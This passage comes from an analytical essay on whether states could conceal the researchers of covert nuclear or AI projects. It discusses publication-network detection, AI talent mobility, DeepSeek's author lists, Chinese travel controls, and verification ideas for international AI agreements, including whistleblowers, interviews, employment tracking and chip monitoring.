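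Openness does not always discourage a host, either. Strider (2026), which sells security research, describes a newspaper investigation that found Australian academics writing papers on secure communications with scientists from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The Australian education department responded by sending the country's vice-chancellors a warning letter.

### Can a network of papers reveal a weapons programme?

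Joske worked from individual names, but a computer can look for patterns among all the authors in a field. Much of this research comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that works on nonproliferation. Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues studied how influence spreads through nuclear science over time. They wanted to add to network centrality, a standard measure that scores scientists by their position among co-authors or citations, by including how ideas travel through those links. This could help an analyst decide which scientists would matter most if they stopped publishing.

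Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024), in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, tried to infer scientists' research goals before they reached them. Their method treats a career as a series of decisions and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which goal would explain the sequence of papers. A Bayesian step updates the probability of each goal as new papers appear. They tested the method on 29,196 Scopus records about a civil nuclear technology and called the result a proof of concept.

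A simplified, invented example shows how censorship could mislead such a method. Suppose 1% of authors in a field are working towards a particular technology. Each of their papers has a 30% chance of being on a telltale topic, compared with 10% for other authors' papers.

| What the author publishes | Probability that the author is working towards the technology |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| Three telltale papers and two others | 14% |
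| Only the two others, because a censor withheld the rest | 0.6% |

A censored author looks less suspicious than somebody who has published nothing. A program can correct for this only if it estimates how many papers are missing, as Flerov did in his head when nobody followed up his discovery. Thomas and colleagues recognise that they see only part of what scientists do, but because their test case was civil, they could not find out how well the method works when a state chooses which part they see.

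Choosing which papers to include is another difficulty. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023), which tried to forecast how expertise develops, drew on 531,000 papers from Web of Science and 105,000 from Scopus, all from 2015 to 2021. The Web of Science papers had to contain at least one keyword from a list that included "plutonium" and "centrifuge", but also "civil engineer" and "international community". Broad terms are a sensible way to avoid missing a disguised paper, but they also bring in many authors with no connection to nuclear weapons.

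That matters because even a low false-positive rate, the share of innocent authors whom a tool flags, can produce far more false matches than real ones. Suppose a tool screens 100,000 authors, of whom 50 work for a hidden programme. If it catches 90% of the 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, an analyst receives 45 recruits mixed with about 1,000 innocent people. To know whether its own tool does better, a government would have to test it on a real concealed programme whose full staff list is known, and few such programmes have come to light.

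Trade records may be more productive to search. *Signals in the Noise*, by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear threats, reports that machine learning on more than four million records produced 50 new leads for people to review. That is few enough to investigate one by one, though the leads were suspicions about companies, not confirmed smuggling.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses scientific papers more modestly, to check what governments tell it. After the discoveries in Iraq, its board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept the protocol must declare even nuclear fuel cycle research that involves no nuclear material, which Iraq had not had to do. The agency's analysts compare these declarations with other information, including published papers. If a paper on enrichment comes from a laboratory that the state did not declare, they can ask the state about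 it. Iraq's scientists had avoided ordering reports through the agency's own database because they worried about this kind of question.

Such checks depend on scientists continuing to publish. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) examines the broader question of whether technology that helps to hide nuclear work is improving faster than technology that detects it. It simulates AI steadily improving concealment while detection improves in occasional steps, and finds that uncertainty about who is building a bomb could grow. This result follows partly from the assumed growth rates, so it is best read as a warning about a possible trend.

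### A pattern in the deaths of scientists

In the spring of 2026, American politicians and online commentators began to see a pattern in the deaths and disappearances of people connected to nuclear and space research. Chen, Stambaugh and Boyette (2026), in *At least 10 people tied to sensitive US research have died*, reported that the FBI was looking for links and that a congressional committee had opened an inquiry. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, said a coincidence was "very unlikely", but authorities had established no links.

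Several of the cases had separate explanations. Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was killed by a former classmate who also carried out a mass shooting at Brown University. Police arrested a suspect in the killing of the astrophysicist Carl Grillmair and said the suspect had not known him. Both accounts appear in News Ghana's *FBI Seeks Links in Deaths of US Nuclear and Space Scientists*. The daughter of Michael Hicks, who had studied comets and asteroids for NASA, told CNN that he had known medical problems and that she did not understand the supposed connection.

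The list had no fixed rule for membership. Lubin's *12 científicos en EE. UU. han muerto o desaparecido* covers twelve cases, including a researcher of unidentified flying objects. The list also included a retired general and a worker at Los Alamos. People who choose the members of a group after the deaths can always make it look unusual by adding whoever seems to fit.

Ten or twelve cases are weak evidence of a pattern, as a rough calculation shows. If only 20,000 Americans counted as scientists or staff tied to sensitive research, and 0.3% of them died each year, there would be 240 deaths over four years. Someone looking for a pattern would need to find something odd in only one death in twenty to list twelve. The real number of eligible people is probably larger. News Ghana cites security analysts who put the number of top-secret clearance holders in the nuclear and aerospace sectors above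 700,000.

A TikTok user claimed that Joshua LeBlanc, a NASA engineer who died in a car fire in 2025, was alive and working secretly for the government, according to All That's Interesting's *Millennial Man's Theory About The Missing Scientists Goes Viral* (2026). A foreign intelligence analyst might make the same inference about a missing physicist, but a forensic laboratory had identified LeBlanc's body. The older weapons programmes also give the theory little support, because they usually hid recruits behind a leave of absence, a dull employer or a change of address. A staged death would prompt questions from police, a coroner and grieving relatives that a letter from a post-office box would have avoided.

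Even if most cases on the list have ordinary explanations, some remain unresolved. Melissa Casias, the Los Alamos worker, disappeared in June 2025, and a hiker found her body almost a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Inconclusive autopsy adds to mystery of Los Alamos lab worker found dead* (2026) reported in August that the medical investigator had found a fatal gunshot wound but could not determine the manner of death. Her family has called for a more thorough investigation, and the FBI had not established a link between her death and the others. Investigators will probably fail to explain some deaths out of a few hundred, whether or not anyone is targeting scientists.

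## 2023–2026: How visible AI researchers are now

The nuclear and space researchers on that list made the news when they died or disappeared, but leading AI researchers can make it by changing jobs. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced that she was leaving because the role was taking a toll on her health. Days later a technology news site reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to help build better ones. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* recounts the move and adds that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI the month before, and that John Jumper, who shares a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had left Google for Anthropic.

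A state hiding a recruit would want to conceal the departure, the destination and the purpose of the work. The press reported all three for Weng within about a week. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, though many are presumably not AI researchers.

Most moves never reach the press, but they leave other traces. AI researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, before peer review, so their names and often their employer become public as soon as the work is finished. Conference programmes list speakers, as they did in Heisenberg's day. Many researchers also have a LinkedIn profile that lists their employers with dates, and an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records who changed which file and when. An employer can hold back a paper or refuse a conference trip, but it has to ask researchers to take down their profiles and code accounts,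 because those belong to them.

### Mapping DeepSeek from its papers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model rivalled leading American ones. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used the five papers the company had posted since January 2024 to work out who had built the model.

1. They collected every name on the five papers, 223 in all.
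2. They searched for the names in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and found profiles for 211.
3. They extracted each person's papers, citations and past institutions. At least one institution was known for 201 people.
4. They compared the author lists and found 31 people on all five, whom they called the key team.

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model also sorted people by job, naming 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. That is nearly four times as many people as Groves's London office set out to find in 1943, when it was looking for up to fifty German nuclear scientists. The R1 paper marked 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors, including all four core contributors to an earlier paper on a coding model, so a reader could tell who was probably leading the work.

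The Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers in June 2026, covering two more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known institution | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Authors who had ever had an American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
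| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

The share of authors with a known institution fell from 90% to 76%. The update used a stricter rule for including people, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. Still, newcomers with short publication records probably explain much of the fall. In the first study, the ten people who had a profile but no institution had published an average of only 4.4 works each. The method works best on experienced researchers and could miss someone DeepSeek hired straight after their degree.

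Some of the matches also look wrong. The current employers that OpenAlex lists for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital in Boston and the American branch of a drug company. Neither seems likely to employ someone who was building DeepSeek's language models, so OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other people of the same name, a common problem with Chinese names in Latin letters. In 2025 OpenAlex placed 30 of the 201 authors outside China. Some may have moved, but any false matches would exaggerate how many had worked abroad and how much they had published.

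An author list is also a poor guide to the size of a company. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* put DeepSeek's staff at about 130 in March 2025, three months after the V3 report listed 197 authors. The extra names could belong to interns, former employees or staff of DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund with about 200 employees. The figure of 130 could also have been out of date.

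Still, the study found a pattern that nobody at a single university could have seen. The 49 authors with American experience had been at 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had hosted more than three of them. Similarly, each station clerk who sold a physicist a rail ticket to New Mexico saw an ordinary sale.

American laboratories publish names too. Zegart and Johnston used the 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1 model as a comparison group. A system card describes a model's safety tests and gives little detail on how the company built it. OpenAI thus named hundreds of its staff while keeping its method to itself, nearly the reverse of what the Soviet Union did with Korolev.

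### Fewer papers after a move to industry

Researchers who join companies are harder to follow through their papers because they publish less. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, describe them as "exiting the data precisely when their trajectories become most interesting". To track 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, Akcigit and colleagues linked a large database of papers to the US Census Bureau's confidential job records, which come from state unemployment insurance and cover over 95% of private-sector employment. These records show where people worked and what they earned, whether or not they published.

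The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. If 68% of the researchers wrote 32% of the papers, the average academic wrote about four and a half times as many papers as the average researcher in a company.

That gap could exist simply because people who like writing papers stay in universities. To test the effect of the move itself, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and before them the two groups' output had been following similar trends. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry differed from the others as follows:

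- Their chance of publishing any paper in a given year was 30 percentage points lower, a fall of about a third.
- They published about 65% fewer papers a year.
- Their chance of patenting in a given year was 6 points higher.
- They had 530% more patents a year, or more than six times as many.
- They earned 63% more.

The fall of 30 percentage points was a drop of one third, so about 90% of these researchers had been publishing in a given year before they moved to industry. If the comparison group kept up that rate, roughly 60% of those who moved still published in a given year, and the other 40% had stopped, at least for a time.

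Patents replace some of the lost information, since they name the inventors and usually the company that owns them. But they typically appear 18 months or more after the application. The 530% increase also started from a very low base, and most of the researchers who moved still had no patent in a given year.

By the early 2020s, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers were moving to industry each year, up from 2.2% around 2010. In a country with 1,000 academic AI researchers, 34 would move each year, and about ten of those would publish nothing in a given later year because they had moved. Those who leave are often people whose absence colleagues abroad would notice. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their research afterwards tended to be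 less novel and have less impact.

Akcigit and colleagues' figures may understate the effect today. They cover moves only up to 2018, four years before ChatGPT set off a race between companies to build language models. They also include only researchers who have published, so anyone who joined a company without ever writing a paper is missing. And they can't separate the decline in publishing caused by employers forbidding it from the decline caused by researchers having less time or reason to write. Companies seldom make their publication rules public, so it is easier to measure the effect of the rules than to find out what they are.

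Some academics also work for a company without leaving their university. The share of their income from second jobs grew after 2017, and the job records leave out most consulting, so the true share is probably higher. A university address on a paper therefore shows little about its author's other work, just as a German lecture list in 1942 showed little about a lecturer's other work.

### Closed floors and unnamed employers

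Safe Superintelligence may have gone further than any other AI company in hiding its staff. Ilya Sutskever founded it after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. Israel Hayom (2025), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn. Candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before interviewing at its offices. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, wrote that the company was almost absent from LinkedIn, had no sign at its Tel Aviv office, and let many of its staff work from home.

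The instruction about LinkedIn comes from unnamed sources, but anyone can check whether the profiles are missing. This secrecy protects junior staff most. Everyone in the field knew who founded the company, and the press reported that investors valued it at about $30 billion and that its chief executive left for Meta.

The larger laboratories let outsiders know who works for them and put more effort into limiting what their own staff can see. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the American intelligence services to watch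 for risks among its own staff. These measures resemble the compartmentalization Groves practised, but the laboratories' employees can tell their families where they work.

For some of these details, the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Others came from the companies themselves. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risks, and OpenAI said that it treats protecting its technology as a matter of national importance. In its filing before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic also stated that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Arthur Adams also used a false identity, along with a sham company, to get near the Chicago laboratory in 1944. Visible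 staff are also easier to find in person, and Constantin mentions a Russian who faces charges of stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

Companies also use codenames for unreleased projects. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of people it was thinking of hiring. Whatever the court decides, codenames offer less protection in an industry where people often change employers than they did at a Soviet atomic plant, whose workers knew its secret names but could not take a job with a rival. An interviewer who has learned a codename from one former Apple employee can use it to question the next.

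### Permission to leave China

For years, China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Since 2025, journalists have reported that it is extending these controls to private AI companies. The reports rely mostly on anonymous sources.

In March 2025, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to surrender their passports. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this, or how many people it affected. That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not formally banned such trips.

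By May 2026 the controls seemed to have become stricter. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, says that government agencies had begun to require some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had only needed to report their plans. Officials chose people for the list based on their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many people were on the list, and neither the ministry responsible nor the two companies replied to its questions.

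In September Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, a Taiwanese account of that report, stresses that families needed approval to travel but were not completely banned from it, and that it was unclear whether every family faced the same standard. Soviet officials also controlled families in the closed towns, but those families already lived inside the fence.

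The best-documented measure is a set of new, published exit and entry rules that came into force on 15 September 2026. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that the rules let the authorities stop anyone they judge a danger to the country's "industrial or technological" security from leaving China. The rules confirm that the state has the power to do what Bloomberg's sources described, but not that any particular researcher is on a list or that the earlier restrictions happened as reported.

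DeepSeek has kept naming its staff, publishing papers with long author lists in December 2025 and April 2026, after the reports about passports. Travel limits remove other traces, such as conference talks and visits to foreign laboratories. They also give an ordinary explanation for a Chinese researcher who stops appearing abroad, and over time could reduce the foreign affiliations that Zegart and Johnston used to map careers. The AI researcher Toby Walsh joked to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that for the talent China had brought home, "these might be one way journeys". Bloomberg raised the possibility that ambitious engineers would instead leave earlier, before anyone thought them important enough to restrict.

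### Classified AI work in the United States

The American government has openly announced several of its AI projects but kept parts of them secret. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has a public programme, the Genesis Mission, to apply AI to scientific research. ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, an interview with an executive of a federal contractor, discusses the programme and the defence of classified AI systems. The contractor sponsored the episode, so although it is reasonable evidence that such systems exist, it is weak evidence of how well they work.

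Among leading laboratories, Google has the best-documented link to classified work. According to the Financial Express article *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, which relays a BBC investigation, Google signed agreements in 2026 that let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. Around 600 employees had signed a petition against such work in April. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there, resigned in June and explained why in a blog post. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in the autumn and spoke to the BBC, Liguori despite restrictions in her employment contract.

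The people who resigned said that Google could see little of how the military used its models and had no clear power to stop a particular use. Google replied that it followed a consistent process for such contracts, and it has said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both sides describe an arrangement that hides what the models do after delivery. The researchers who built the models still had a publicly known employer and public profiles, and the resignations showed that they could still complain.

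Much less is public about security clearances, which are government permission to see classified information. Some staff would presumably need a clearance to support models on classified networks, but it is unclear how many AI researchers have one. None of the reports on Google describes a researcher leaving public life to join a government project.

Other government work on AI has become less open. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, August 2026) reported on confidential talks about making AI systems safer, while members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as improvised. By then Congress was also asking why the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

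Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) added in November, citing two former officials who spoke on condition of anonymity, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House confirmed that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, but did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre's reports may have stopped because somebody wanted the results kept private, but it had also lost staff. A director hired in April was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute was left to run the centre as well, on a centre budget of $10 million a year.

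## Could a state hide the staff of an AI project?

Reporters could follow the resignations at Google and at the American testing centre because the people who left had public jobs. The staff of a covert AI project might also have public jobs, at an ordinary AI company, so their former colleagues and foreign analysts might notice nothing odd. How well this cover or any of the older techniques would work depends on whether AI research has the features that each technique relied on.

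### Compartmentalization

Officials at the uranium plant in Tennessee could give operators a false account of the process because the operators could run the equipment without understanding it. Similarly, people who label data, replace faulty chips or lay cable in a data centre can do their jobs without knowing which model their work is for.

The researchers who design and train a model know what they are making, but this need not alarm them, because ordinary companies also train large models. A state would only have to hide from them that their model belonged to a project it denied having, much as Biopreparat hid the purpose of its work from many of its scientists. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one of these researchers might therefore get an honest description of a normal AI company, which would not be strong evidence that no covert project exists.

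Compartmentalization would do less to protect an AI project's results. Groves's officers could divide a plant's blueprints so that no single set showed the whole plant. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that secrets about AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. A researcher who has learned a cheaper way to train models can remember it and take it to the next employer.

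### An employer that needs the same people

A cover employer is most convincing when its ordinary business needs the same people as the secret work. Biopreparat did develop vaccines, and the University of California did employ physicists. The Chinese military institutes that existed only on paper had no ordinary business, and a few mismatched author lines exposed them.

AI work has better civilian cover than work on any of the older weapons did. Companies now employ hundreds of researchers to build large AI models, buy huge numbers of chips and keep their methods secret, all for commercial reasons. There was no such private business in atomic bombs in 1943. Payrolls exposed the Iraqi programme, but an AI company's payroll would list AI researchers whether or not some of them worked on a secret government team.

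An observer could still compare a company's resources with its products, as somebody might have compared Biopreparat's staff with its papers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this a sanity check. They would be suspicious, for example, if a major AI company claimed to spend a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, but they treat the check only as a supplement to stronger methods. One reason for caution is that ordinary AI research often fails. Scher cites people in the industry who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint at larger scale, so a company could employ a large team for a year and produce little.

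A treaty would weaken this cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one in which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the largest training runs and the research most likely to advance AI. Under such a treaty, an ordinary company could not explain why it kept a team working on frontier models. The draft would still allow work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics, and some of the specialists in those fields could also build general models. Scher and colleagues therefore want auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research.

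### Papers, names and addresses

Soviet microbiologists could hide weapons work while still publishing because the work also produced harmless results, and because foreign readers could not see how many scientists worked at each institute. Both conditions hold in AI. An observer who sees a researcher publish a new test for language models cannot tell whether it took all year or was a by-product of something larger. AI papers can also have hundreds of authors, and it is often unclear how much each one contributed.

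Flerov's method would also work less well. He could infer a secret programme in 1942 because nobody had followed up his discovery, and physicists had few other reasons to ignore it. If AI companies all stopped publishing on a training method today, the most likely explanation would be that the method was commercially valuable.

Assumed names are the technique least suited to hiding AI researchers. Bohr could travel as Nicholas Baker because few strangers knew his face. Prominent AI researchers have given recorded talks and put their photographs online, so a false name would be easy to see through and far more suspicious than an ordinary change of job. People who share a name already get mixed up in databases. An analyst can usually resolve one such case with a thesis or a photograph, but resolving thousands would take a long time.

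Los Alamos and the Soviet atomic towns gathered thousands of people in one place, and masked addresses kept their birth certificates, ration books and letters from revealing it. AI researchers can use chips from a distance. The draft treaty even covers a company in one country that hires somebody in a second to run chips in a third. If the staff never moved house, there would be no town for an observer to find. A state that feared leaks might still bring them into a guarded building, where neighbours could notice them. Satellites could also spot a large data centre, whatever its postal address.

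### Three hundred recruits among ten thousand

In a hypothetical example, a country has 10,000 AI researchers and a secret project recruits 300 of them. The following year, 95% of the recruits publish nothing. How noticeable this is depends on how many of the other 9,700 researchers also publish nothing that year.

| | 20% of the others silent | 70% of the others silent |
|---|---|---|
| Silent researchers without the project | 2,000 | 7,000 |
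| Silent researchers with the project | 2,225 | 7,075 |
| Excess | 225 | 75 |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 46 |
| Excess in standard deviations | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Share of the silent who are recruits | 13% | 4% |

Chance would almost never produce an excess of 5.6 standard deviations, but it would produce an excess of 1.6 about one year in twenty. The project is the same size in both cases, but when 70% of researchers publish nothing, 210 of the 300 recruits would have published nothing even if nobody had recruited them.

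Company secrecy has made the field less like the first case. Akcigit and colleagues' figures imply that about 40% of academics who join companies publish nothing in any given year afterward. If that rate applied to everyone in the example, the excess would be about 3.4 standard deviations. Recruits from companies that already forbid publishing would add nothing to the count.

A single employer can also stop hundreds of people from publishing at once. Suppose a company with 375 researchers tightens its publication policy, and the share who publish nothing rises from 20% to 80%. That adds 225 researchers who publish nothing, as many as the secret project does, and someone who only counts papers cannot tell the policy change from the secret project.

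Watching a single specialty would help, as it did with the physicists. If all 300 recruits came from a group of 1,000 people, the excess of silent researchers in that group would be 5.2 standard deviations, even with 70% of the others silent. But a new start-up would hire from the same specialty and might stop its staff from publishing. An observer could tell from the count that somebody had hired many of these researchers, but not who.

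### Asking the people who know

If counting papers cannot settle the matter, governments can look for people who know about a project and might talk. Three of the six ways Baker and colleagues propose to verify an AI agreement rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three depend on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. To show how large the groups are, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies have named for three models. The last two columns below apply the earlier calculation about informants to those numbers.

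| Model | Contributors named | Chance of an informant if 1 in 1,000 would talk | If 1 in 100 would talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | 25% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 41% | Over 99% |
| Gemini | 1,254 | 71% | Over 99% |

The lists leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centres. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable these methods are, because a state could limit the secret work to a small, vetted group that it kept under surveillance.

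Whistleblower programmes are meant to increase the share of staff who would talk. Scher's model is the Securities and Exchange Commission, an American financial regulator that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Those informants report companies to their own government, whereas a researcher on a covert project would be reporting a government to foreigners. The draft treaty would therefore grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families and void any contract that forbids them to speak.

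An employee also has to recognise that something is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff privately read some of what their employer has told the verifiers, so they can spot false statements, and arranging regular meetings so that a state cannot easily silence them. This would help staff who had seen the secret work, but would do little for colleagues whose own jobs matched the official description.

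Interviews do not depend on anybody volunteering. Baker and colleagues think that employees could agree on a false story but might struggle to tell it convincingly. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would question people who had worked on restricted research, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But a researcher with something to reveal would then have to say it in front of the state that wanted it hidden. Iraqis faced a similar risk if Kamel was telling the truth about the UN's interpreter.

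As a rough calculation, suppose inspectors may question 5,000 researchers, including the 300 recruits, and each recruit has a 10% chance of giving something away in an interview. Fifty interviews with people chosen at random would then have about a 26% chance of exposing the project, and 500 interviews would have about a 95% chance. About 470 of those 500 people would not be recruits.

Lie detectors could in theory improve those odds. Scher lists them and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, although he acknowledges that polygraphs are not proven reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detection because governments could abuse it.

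Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. He adds that AI research seems harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes, because only its data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, forecasts that AI will make technical collection cheap and flood intelligence services with disinformation, which would make human sources more important. It adds that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a foreign officer will operate, making those sources harder to meet.

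Even a good tip might not lead to an inspection. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own site. In a later paper, Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches instead. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no member has yet used that right.

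### Keeping track of a few thousand careers

Employment monitoring does not depend on informants. Officials would keep a list of people who have done frontier research, check where each of them works, and ask about anyone whose job was unclear. Scher and colleagues include this monitoring in the draft treaty. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The comparison is loose, because the centre helped scientists find work, which gave them a reason to stay in touch.

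Few other proposals include the idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for verifying or enforcing AI agreements.

| Method for finding hidden facilities | Plans that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Power monitoring | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Monitoring researchers' employment | 2 |

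Scher's 2026 catalogue of 28 mechanisms does not list employment monitoring separately, although he is the first author of both plans that include it. The catalogue lists software to monitor work devices at known AI organisations, but that is a different measure. He may have lost confidence in employment monitoring, or he may have counted it as intelligence gathering, which he says could use financial records to detect hiring.

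The best argument for tracking careers is that there may be few people to track. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six recent models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that reveal less, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Other definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate.

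An intelligence agency could follow 5,000 people and know where they work without knowing what they do there. A researcher on a covert team inside a large AI company could truthfully name that company as their employer. The agency's list would also miss new graduates, much as the study of DeepSeek's authors found little information about people with short publication records.

A ban on frontier research would make a secret project's staff harder to find at first and easier to find later. Thousands of people would have to change jobs or subjects at about the same time, and officials would have to pick out the project's few hundred recruits among them. A researcher's silence would be even weaker evidence of secret work than it is now, because the law would require it. After a few years, most former frontier researchers would have settled into other work, and somebody whose job remained vague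 would stand out more. Scher expects a ban to cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

A state could also learn from a tracking system which records to keep in order. After American satellites spotted India's test preparations in 1995, its test teams worked mostly at night in 1998. If verifiers announced that they checked employers and publications, a state would have good reason to make both look ordinary. Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem for verification in general, and suggest publishing some methods, so that all sides can trust them, and keeping others secret.

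However, better hiding brings its own risks. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state building a data centre underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the state would probably have to hire one of them and risk a leak from its staff. Similarly, whoever creates a false employment record is another possible informant.

### Looking for chips instead of people

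The most discussed recent estimates of what a covert project could hide are about chips. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, introduces a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* came out on 9 July 2026, and a researcher named Halstead led its modelling of covert projects, according to Timewell, which published a guide to it.

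Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the model's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and manufacturers' customer records would lead to the rest. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, rewrote parts of the scenario, so the post is not an independent endorsement. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. They conclude that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Neither figure measures how many people a covert project would employ or how likely outsiders would be to notice them.

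Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the remaining 1.5% is about 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The two figures use slightly different units, and a search with Chinese cooperation could find some of the smuggled chips. Still, they suggest hundreds of thousands of chips could be outside a new agreement when it began.

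Whether a hidden project would be dangerous depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, open projects would stay ahead of the hidden one. Under the draft treaty, the large open projects would stop, so the hidden one would not have to keep up with them.

Larger facilities are also harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can detect most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about ten megawatts and need large cooling plants. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that deliberately hides its chips could conceal even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000.

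Researchers can do a good deal with far fewer chips than that. Scher cites a study of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Some of the most important ideas prove useful only at large scale, though, so a team with few chips could make progress but would eventually need more.

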